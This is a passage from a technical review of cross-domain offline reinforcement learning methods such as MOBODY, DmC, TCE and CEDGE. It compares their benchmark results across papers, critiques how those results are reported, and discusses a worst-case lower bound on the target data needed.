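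Ordinary cloning would pull the actor towards source actions that no longer work, so Guo and colleagues weight MOBODY's cloning term by estimated target value. The idea is that an action with twice the average value should get a weight of $e^2\approx7.4$, while an average one gets $e\approx2.7$. (Their printed formula uses the value of the policy's own action instead, which would give more weight to good states than to good logged actions. STC has a similar term, and its formula does use the logged action's value.)

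Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY on 32 tasks in which the target had 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source's gravity or friction. The target dataset had 5,000 medium transitions, and each score is an average over three seeds. MOBODY scored 1427.3 in total, compared with 901.5 for IQL and 893.2 for MOPO, both trained on a plain mixture of source and target data. Its lead over IQL averaged 22 points per task at the two extreme settings and 10 points at the two milder ones. That fits the coverage argument, since a larger mismatch should leave less of the source data usable.

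The ablations cover the 16 walker2d and hopper tasks:

| Version | Total |
|---|---|
| MOBODY | 619.4 |
| CQL in place of its policy learning | 481.5 |
| No state reconstruction | 417.2 |
| Ordinary model trained on target data only | 401.6 |
| Unweighted cloning | 382.8 |

Learning the dynamics from both environments helps, but the cloning weights matter just as much, because a better dynamics model was not enough when the actor still copied poor source actions.

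### DmC: more transitions near the target data

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, so it can generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *DmC* (Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on source transitions and steers it towards generating transitions that resemble the target data.

The steering signal is a nearest-neighbour score. For each source transition $x$, let $\nu_{\text{tar}}$ be the distance to its fifth-nearest target transition and $\nu_{\text{src}}$ the distance to its fifth-nearest source transition. The gap is

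$$\rho(x)=\ln\nu_{\text{tar}}(x)-\ln\nu_{\text{src}}(x)$$

A small $\rho$ means that $x$ is close to the target data. Computing $\rho$ requires no training, and scoring a million source transitions takes less than a minute.

The diffusion model receives this score as an input during training, except for a random quarter of the time. It therefore learns to remove noise both with and without the score. During generation, DmC asks for transitions that are close to the target and combines the two noise predictions:

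$$\hat\epsilon = w\,\epsilon(x,\text{score})+(1-w)\,\epsilon(x)$$

Setting $w$ above 1 amplifies the effect of the score. DmC adds the generated transitions to the source dataset, then filters and weights the combined set by the same score. It also keeps the actor close to the target's behaviour policy.

The score ties the samples to the target only loosely. With $w=1$, a perfect diffusion model would generate more examples of source transitions with the requested score, but they would all still follow the source dynamics. Any new target behaviour would have to come from exaggerated guidance or from the model's errors.

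With 5,000 target transitions and five seeds, DmC still scored a total of 1632.7 on 36 tasks with altered gravity, compared with 1160.7 for OTDF and 825.0 for plain mixing. On 36 tasks with restricted joints, it scored 1902.2, compared with 1547.6 for OTDF.

An experiment on the ant with altered gravity and medium source data separates generation from guidance:

| Version | Medium target data | Medium-expert | Expert |
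|---|---|---|---|
| No generated data | 23.6 | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Generated from target data | 25.4 | 23.7 | 24.2 |
| Generated from source data, no guidance | 46.8 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| DmC | 56.9 | 47.5 | 36.1 |

Le Pham Van and colleagues found that unguided samples tend to reproduce the source distribution, yet these samples produced about half of the total gain. Much of DmC's success on these tasks therefore has little to do with moving data towards the target, and may instead come from a larger and smoother dataset.

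### Source states with target dynamics

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the source a smaller role. Their method, TCE (target-aligned coverage expansion), uses the source to decide which states to cover and the target data to decide what happens there. It builds each transition in four steps:

1. A diffusion-type model generates a state. Its training data are the target states and the 20% of source states whose transitions lie nearest to the target data.
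2. A second model, trained only on target data, generates the next state.
3. An inverse model, also trained only on target data, supplies the action.
4. A reward model trained on both datasets supplies the reward.

For the warehouse robot, TCE might take a leaning posture from the old logs, discard the stride that followed, and generate the movement that the worn robot would make instead. TCE generates as many transitions as the source dataset contained, adds the 5,000 real target transitions, and trains IQL on the combined data with a constraint that keeps the learned policy close to the target's behaviour policy. A second version also keeps some of the nearest source transitions.

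On 36 tasks with altered limbs, average scores over five seeds were 2065.2 for TCE without source transitions, 1731.8 for TCE with them, 1274.3 for OTDF, 988.1 for MOBODY and 798.0 for plain mixing. On eight tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen or opens a door, TCE without source transitions scored 513.6 and OTDF scored 429.2.

Three-quarters of TCE's lead over OTDF on tasks with altered limbs came from the 12 tasks with expert target data. TCE scored about 82 on halfcheetah tasks where OTDF scored about 10, and it scored 98 to 100 on hopper tasks. TCE suits expert data because its second model learns which next states the target's behaviour policy reached, so the transitions it generates show expert movements.

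Kim and colleagues also varied the share of source states and measured the generated transitions against the target simulator:

| Share of source states used | Action error | Next-state error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.038 | 0.016 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.024 | 55.8 |
| 20% | 0.066 | 0.029 | 57.4 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.046 | 52.1 |
| 90% | 0.118 | 0.052 | 50.9 |

In the first row, TCE used no source states and averaged 54.6, compared with 22.2 for plain mixing. Adding the best share of source states raised the average by only another 2.8 points. About 92% of the gain over plain mixing therefore came from data generated from five target episodes, with the source data used only to train the reward model. Wider coverage seems to help, but it accounts for little of the gain. In DmC's ant experiment, by contrast, generating from the target data helped much less than generating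 from the source data.

The order in which the parts of a transition are generated matters more than the share of source states. A version that generated the action, reward and next state together had a next-state error of 0.159 and scored 46.5, even with the best share of source states.

### Guiding whole runs

MOBODY builds its runs one step at a time, and each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If each prediction added an error of 1 mm and existing errors grew by 10% per step, the total error would be 6 mm after 5 steps and 20 cm after 32. Yang and colleagues propose generating all the steps of a run at once to avoid this build-up.

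Their method, CEDGE, trains a diffusion model on source runs. While the model removes noise from a new run $\tau$, CEDGE nudges the run towards a lower "energy":

$$\mathcal{E}(\tau)=\sum_t\Big[\underbrace{\ln\frac{P_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{tar}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}}_{\text{dynamics}}-\underbrace{\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{return}}+\underbrace{\ln\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}_{\text{behaviour}}\Big]$$

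The first term is DARA's log ratio, which two classifiers estimate. The second favours runs with high predicted returns. The third discourages actions that were common only because the source's behaviour policy chose them often. In practice each term has its own weight.

CEDGE then discards generated runs with poor dynamics scores, keeps the remaining runs with the highest predicted returns, and trains IQL on them together with the target data. Adapting to a new target requires new energy terms but not a new diffusion model, which cuts the time on halfcheetah from about 7.4 hours to 3.7. *xTED* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also works with whole runs, but it uses diffusion to edit recorded source runs and includes tests on real robots.

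The energy comes from an exact formula in which the ideal target distribution equals the source distribution multiplied by $e^{-\mathcal{E}(\tau)}$. Any run that the source never produces therefore gets zero probability. If every target step lands in a slightly different place than in the source, the exact version has the same coverage limit as a filter. CEDGE avoids this limit only because its neural networks also give some probability to runs they have never seen.

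The classifiers are another weak point. Le Pham Van and colleagues found that DARA's classifiers gave nearly the same output for every source transition in the ant environment. When they guided DmC with such classifiers, its total score on three ant tasks fell from 140.5 to 65.7, though its scores on walker2d hardly changed.

On MOBODY's 32 gravity and friction tasks, CEDGE scored 1504.2 in total, about 2 points per task more than MOBODY, again over three seeds. The trajectories it generates are also shorter than the paper's motivation suggests, at 32 steps for hopper and walker2d and only four for halfcheetah and ant.

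Yang and colleagues include the baseline that most of these papers omit. They trained IQL on different data for the 16 halfcheetah and walker2d tasks. The table adds MOBODY's scores on the same tasks:

| Training data or method | Halfcheetah | Walker2d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 243.4 | 166.3 | 409.7 |
| Target only | 323.9 | 411.5 | 735.3 |
| Plain mixing | 316.4 | 232.0 | 548.4 |
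| Target data and unguided generated runs | 154.3 | 141.6 | 295.9 |
| CEDGE | 373.7 | 453.5 | 827.2 |
| MOBODY | 422.3 | 406.1 | 828.4 |

Training on the target data alone achieves two-thirds of the improvement that CEDGE and MOBODY each show over simply mixing the source and target data. Both methods outscore target-only training by about 6 points per task on average. CEDGE beat target-only training on 15 of the 16 tasks, though sometimes by less than a point, while MOBODY scored slightly below it on walker2d.

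### Wrong actions, drifting runs and impossible samples

An inverse model can be wrong even when the transition is possible. If two actions lead to the same next state, training with squared error makes the model predict their average, which may not lead to that state. Both STC and TCE have this weakness, and TCE also has no forward check. Its inverse model returns an action for any generated pair of states, even if no action connects them.

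MOBODY starts from a real state and action, so its first prediction may be good even when later ones drift. Disagreement between its models can reveal some of that drift, but not errors they share. MOBODY beat plain mixing by 5 points per task when Kim and colleagues tested it on altered limbs, compared with 16 points in the original paper's gravity and friction tests. A shared transition function may suit a change in gravity better than a change in the body, although the datasets also differed.

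Diffusion models can produce samples that look realistic but violate the target environment's dynamics. A generated stride may have ordinary joint angles and an ordinary command but place the foot 10 cm farther than the worn hip can reach. Nearest-neighbour distance may not detect this error, because the stride still resembles a real one. The critic can then overestimate the stride's value. Model-generated next states ruined SPOT's policies, which shows how harmful such errors can be.

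Kim and colleagues analyse the choice between real source transitions and generated ones. If a fraction $w$ of the transitions comes from the source and the rest from a learned model $\hat P_{\text{tar}}$, then the policy's return under the mixed dynamics exceeds its true target return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(w\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{src}},P_{\text{tar}})\big]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\hat P_{\text{tar}},P_{\text{tar}})\big]\Big)$$

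The bound's first term is the error from using source transitions, and the second is the error from generating replacements. Replacing source data makes sense only when the second error is smaller. The bound is as loose as the earlier ones, but its prediction matched the experiments. Keeping some source transitions helped TCE when gravity changed a little but hurt it when the change was large.

CEDGE had the same difficulty with a mild mismatch. On halfcheetah with half the normal gravity, IQL scored 45.0 when trained on uncorrected source data alone. CEDGE replaced those data with generated runs and scored 2.5.

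## When do the specialised methods fail?

CEDGE's score of 2.5, on a task where uncorrected source data gave 45.0, is an obvious failure. Other failures are easier to miss, because a method can beat plain mixing and still do no better than ignoring the source. Wen and colleagues tested three methods on nine tasks under four kinds of mismatch, always with IQL as the base algorithm. The table sets their totals beside the 530.6 that IQL scored in the same paper with a tenth of the target data and no source data:

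| Training | Altered mass | Joint noise | Restricted joints | Altered limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 530.6 | 530.6 | 530.6 | 530.6 |
| Plain mixing | 351.2 | 380.8 | 458.8 | 431.7 |
| DARA | 546.6 | 609.7 | 335.1 | 232.6 |
| SRPO | 614.0 | 580.0 | 488.6 | 430.8 |
| IGDF | 639.1 | 654.9 | 538.3 | 525.7 |

IGDF beats plain mixing by 80 to 288 points. It beats target-only training by 108 points with altered mass and 124 with joint noise, but by only 8 with restricted joints, and it trails by 5 with altered limbs. The last two differences are well within the variation between seeds. With altered limbs, IGDF scores below target-only training on seven of the nine tasks, but a 26-point gain on hopper's medium-expert data keeps the totals close.

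Even the specialised methods' successes are narrow. With altered mass or joint noise, about three-quarters of IGDF's lead over target-only training came from the medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d. Those target datasets are small, and IQL scored only 13.1 and 12.3 respectively when trained on them alone. On the walker2d medium-replay data, IGDF scored 79.2 with altered mass and 58.4 with joint noise, but only 17.0 with restricted joints and 11.5 with altered limbs. The dynamics mismatch may not be the only reason for that drop, because the source data for restricted joints and altered limbs came from stored training runs rather than from policies of a matching grade.

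DARA did much worse than plain mixing in those two columns. On walker2d's medium-expert data with altered limbs, IQL scored 111.7 on target data alone, 87.6 with plain mixing and 13.6 with DARA. Wen and colleagues blame the unbounded log ratio, although they capped it. Even the capped penalty can cancel walker2d's reward for staying upright. This may have contributed to the low score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because hopper earns the same reward and lost only 3 points over its three tasks with restricted joints.

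### Mild and severe mismatches

Wen and colleagues also enlarged the hopper's head step by step, and report that DARA's performance fell quickly while IGDF held up better. A larger mismatch doesn't always separate the methods so neatly. Xia and colleagues give scores for halfcheetah at four strengths of gravity, with medium data from both environments and 5,000 target transitions:

| Target gravity | Plain mixing | BOSA | DARA | IGDF | OTDF | DmC | LoDADA |
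|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 12.9 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 times | 43.7 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| 2 times | 31.1 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| 5 times | 20.9 | 11.3 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 40.2 | 71.1 |

In the first three rows, no specialised method beat plain mixing by more than 1.3 points, and at double gravity none beat it at all. At half gravity there was probably little to correct, since IQL also scored 45.0 in the CEDGE experiments with source data alone. At a tenth of normal gravity, every method failed.

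The methods differ clearly only at five times normal gravity, where most of the averages are unreliable. IGDF's 30.1 has a spread of ±34.0 across five seeds, and plain mixing's 20.9 has one of ±21.5, so some runs probably learned to move well while others didn't. LoDADA's lead is more convincing because its spread is only ±1.6. (Each strength of gravity has its own reference returns, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.)

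### The ODRL benchmark

Most of these results come from people testing a method of their own. Lyu and colleagues built *ODRL* because researchers kept designing their own altered environments, which made it hard to tell whose method was best. It has 80 walking and running tasks, 24 tasks for a simulated hand, and 18 mazes. Its best-known findings come from different settings, and in most of them the learner could still act in at least one environment. In this table, "live" means that it could, and "fixed" means that it had only a dataset:

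| Finding | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No method did best everywhere | Live | Live |
| Ordinary algorithms on mixed data often matched or beat specialised ones | Live or fixed | Live or fixed |
| Expert source data didn't ensure a better policy | Fixed | Live or fixed |
| A larger mismatch wasn't always harder | Live | Fixed |
| Performance in the source didn't predict performance in the target | Live | Live or fixed |

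The evidence for the finding about larger mismatches includes an ant whose ankles could turn through 40° in the source but only 8° in the target. Almost every method did well on it. The ant may have been able to rely on its hips, and its score is relative only to an expert with the same stiff ankles.

When the learner could interact with both environments, it took a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. PAR, which lowers source rewards where a learned representation of the next state doesn't match the target's dynamics, did best on the walking robots. It failed on the hand tasks, where its critic often badly overestimated values. VGDF also did well on the walking robots and failed on the hand tasks, perhaps because it needs a model of the target's dynamics and a hand is hard to model.

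When the source data was a fixed expert dataset and the agent could interact with the target environment, RLPD was the only method that performed consistently well on the hand tasks. It trains many critics and stabilises them with layer normalisation, but does not correct for dynamics mismatch. In that setting, the choice of base algorithm mattered more than whether a method included such a correction.

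No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes when both environments were live, and most scored zero with a live source and a fixed target dataset. The ant's body is the same in both mazes and only the walls differ, so most source transitions are correct in the target. The few false ones occur at the walls and determine which route works, as in the ditch problem but on a larger scale. However, Xia and colleagues report gains for LoDADA on maze and hand tasks with both datasets fixed.

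*ODRL*'s own tests with two fixed datasets, reported in an appendix, are much smaller. They cover IQL and TD3+BC with plain mixing, DARA on top of IQL, and BOSA. The tasks are an ant with half or five times the friction, and walker2d with a moderately or severely restricted foot joint. Lyu and colleagues held one dataset at medium quality and varied the other. IQL and TD3+BC beat DARA and BOSA on some tasks. With five times the friction, expert data made IQL and BOSA worse, and random target data gave poor results throughout.

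These tests used the same settings for every task, which Lyu and colleagues say partly explains some of the weak scores. They also predate OTDF and the 2026 methods, leave out IGDF, and have no target-only baseline. The benchmark is entirely simulated, and a real robot may have several mismatches at once, such as worn hip joints and a slippery floor. DARA was tested on a real A1 robot, but those tests also lacked a target-only policy for comparison.

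### Too much target data, or too little

A specialised method adds little when target data are plentiful. On walker2d's medium-expert data, adding two million source transitions from a lighter robot, filtered by IGDF, raised IQL's score only from 111.7 to 112.1. Wen and colleagues also varied the share of target data from 5% to 50% and found that IGDF stayed ahead of plain mixing and SRPO. They add that the best proportion of source data to keep may change as the target data grow, so users may need to retune it.

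When target data is scarce, a method can beat plain mixing and still produce a policy too weak to use. Qiao and colleagues found that OTDF with DVDF beat plain mixing by 67% with restricted joints and 5,000 target transitions, compared with 23% with a tenth of D4RL. But the 67% lead amounted to less than 6 points, and the robot scored only about a seventh as much as an expert.

In the OTDF paper, Lyu and colleagues report much better results than Qiao and colleagues, with about the same number of target transitions and the same general kind of mismatch. Plain mixing averaged 33.1 and OTDF 43.0, compared with 8.7 and 11.4 in Qiao and colleagues' runs. Lyu and colleagues used the restricted robot as the target, whose expert has a different reference return, while Qiao and colleagues used the standard one. Qiao and colleagues also included random datasets, which lower the average. Learning from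 5,000 target transitions is therefore not equally difficult in every experiment.

Ordinary offline methods can sometimes work with very little target data. In the CEDGE experiments, target-only training beat plain mixing and averaged a score of 46 on 5,000 medium transitions. *ODRL*'s medium policies perform about a third to half as well as an expert, so target-only training roughly matched the policies that produced its data.

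### Good data and bad data

The DVDF paper also makes it possible to separate the older filters' results by dataset grade. Source and target data have the same grade here, the source robot has restricted joints, and each cell adds up scores for four robots with 10% of the target data:

| Grade | Plain mixing | BOSA | DARA | IGDF | OTDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.9 | 76.6 | 24.5 | 37.3 | 16.7 |
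| Medium | 232.6 | 183.9 | 235.2 | 239.3 | 217.6 |
| Medium-replay | 121.7 | 82.6 | 120.9 | 122.3 | 92.1 |
| Medium-expert | 257.7 | 229.4 | 259.8 | 272.1 | 273.0 |
| Expert | 313.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 330.6 | 387.1 |

OTDF did worse than plain mixing on the three lower grades of data but gained 74 points with expert data. Much of this pattern is probably due to its constraint on the actor, which keeps the policy close to the target's behaviour policy. This helps if the behaviour policy was an expert but hurts if it was still learning. By contrast, BOSA did best with random data, almost entirely because of hopper and ant, and did worse than plain mixing with every other grade.

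Expert data sometimes lowered scores in the fixed-data tests in *ODRL*, so OTDF's gain with expert data doesn't hold in general. Expert data covers a narrow range of states and rarely includes recoveries from a stumble. The expert's gait may also depend on the exact dynamics of its own robot.

### The same method in different papers

IGDF and OTDF look much better in some papers than in others. The next table gives each method's average gain or loss per task against the plain-mixing baseline:

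| Experimenters | Mismatch | Target data | BOSA | DARA | IGDF | OTDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Altered mass | 10% | +23.7 | +21.7 | +32.0 | – |
| Wen and colleagues | Restricted joints | 10% | – | −13.7 | +8.8 | – |
| Qiao and colleagues | Restricted joints | 10% | −5.0 | −0.1 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Restricted joints | 5,000 | – | – | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Restricted joints | About 5,000 | −18.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +9.8 |
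| Xia and colleagues | Gravity and friction | 5,000 | −2.1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +3.5 |

Each method does best in the paper that introduced it. IGDF gained 9 to 32 points per task in its own paper and at most 2.6 in the others. OTDF gained nearly 10 in its own and at most 3.5 elsewhere. BOSA's only positive figure uses scores from its own paper. DmC probably fits this pattern. It led OTDF by 13 points per task in its own paper's gravity tests. Xia and colleagues report that LoDADA beat the strongest baseline by 15.5%, which implies that DmC led OTDF by only about 1 point in their tests.

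Some of this reflects different tests. OTDF's own experiments, for instance, include many expert target datasets, which suit it. But the second and third rows come from quite similar tests, both using a tenth of D4RL as target data and a source robot with nearly immobile joints. On the nine tasks they share, IGDF's total was 538.3 in Wen and colleagues' runs and 374.7 in Qiao and colleagues'. Its lead over plain mixing was 80 points in the former and 6 in the latter. On hopper's medium-expert data, IGDF scored 96.0 in one paper and 11.6 in the other.

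Two known differences may account for part of the gap. Qiao and colleagues collected source data to match each target grade, whereas Wen and colleagues used data from a stored training run. Qiao and colleagues also kept 25% of the source data for IGDF, while Wen and colleagues had kept 75% on walker2d. If changes like these can remove nearly all of a filter's advantage, an engineer shouldn't count on the published gain on a new robot.

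Agreement between papers can also be misleading. With restricted joints and the random datasets left out, the DVDF and DROCO papers report identical totals for plain mixing, BOSA, DARA, IGDF and OTDF, so they must share one set of baseline runs. The DmC and TCE papers likewise report the same totals for OTDF and plain mixing as the OTDF paper. Because of this reuse, the four papers provide only two independent sets of baseline results.

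Papers usually use five training seeds, though the MOBODY and CEDGE papers used three. Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the result varies for one set of target transitions, but not how much it would change if the target data were collected again. For a dataset of five episodes, collecting new data could change the result more than changing the seed.

### Choosing settings without trying the policy

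If the warehouse engineers have no simulator of the worn robot, they could choose the version of a method that performs best in a simulator of the healthy robot, but *ODRL* suggests that this would be unreliable. VGDF performed well in the target and poorly in the source on an ant with half the friction in the target, while DARC often did the opposite.

Researchers who can run the target simulator can test several versions of a method and report the best one, and this advantage is hard to remove from their results. If two versions are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 5 points, always reporting the higher one adds about 2.8 points. That is more than most of the gains in the last four rows of the table above. The effect was smaller in IGDF's main results, which use the better of its weighted and unweighted versions on some tasks. This added about 4 points to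 the nine-task total with altered mass and about 8 with joint noise, an average of less than 1 point per task in both cases.

Qiao and colleagues handled this better than most with DVDF. They used target returns from only four tasks to choose its settings, then kept those settings for all the others. *ODRL* used a single group of settings, which is even closer to what the engineers could do, and the specialised methods looked weakest there.

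### Is some failure unavoidable?

Better filters might fix some of these problems, but there is also a limit on what any method can promise. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has a fixed source dataset and can act in the target. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the learner knows neither environment's dynamics. It has to find a policy whose expected return in the target is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the worst case, the number of target samples it needs is at least proportional to

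$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The best known online methods need about the same number, up to logarithmic factors, with no source data at all.

This holds even if the two environments are very similar. The proof allows the total variation distance between them to be at most $\alpha$ at every state and action, for any $\alpha$ from $48\varepsilon/H^2$ up to 1. With $H=10$ steps per episode and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the result applies even at $\alpha=0.0048$. The theorem holds for any amount of source data.

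Suppose one command works 50% of the time in the target and another works 50.5% of the time. If success rates in the source may differ from those in the target by half a percentage point, no amount of source data can show which command is better in the target. Only target trials can, and it takes about 80,000 trials of each command before the difference reaches two standard errors.

The example also shows how limited the result is. Choosing the wrong command lowers the return very little, and the theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/48. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, that is about 0.2% of the largest possible return. Qu and colleagues point out that source data from a similar environment may still lead quickly to a fairly good policy. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a large reduction in the target data needed for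 a particular robot. It doesn't address whether source data can make a policy worse.

Learning from a fixed target dataset is generally no easier than learning by acting in the target. A learner that can act in the target could collect the same dataset by running the same behaviour policy, so the lower bound still applies if that policy was chosen without knowledge of the target. Expert data are an exception, because the expert's choices show which actions are good.

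Qu and colleagues show that the learner can do better if it has prior information about the mismatch. They call a shift $\beta$-separable if the source and target transition distributions are at least $\beta$ apart in total variation distance wherever they differ. The learner can then test for differences of that size and reuse source data where it finds none. Their algorithm, HySRL, never needs more target samples than the best online methods, up to logarithmic factors, and often needs fewer. It also beat a leading online method in a small grid world.

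Deterministic robots satisfy the condition with $\beta=1$, because for them any mismatch has a distance of 1. But the theory assumes a finite set of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. The warehouse robot's joint angles are continuous, so the learner can almost never revisit exactly the same posture to check whether an old transition still holds.
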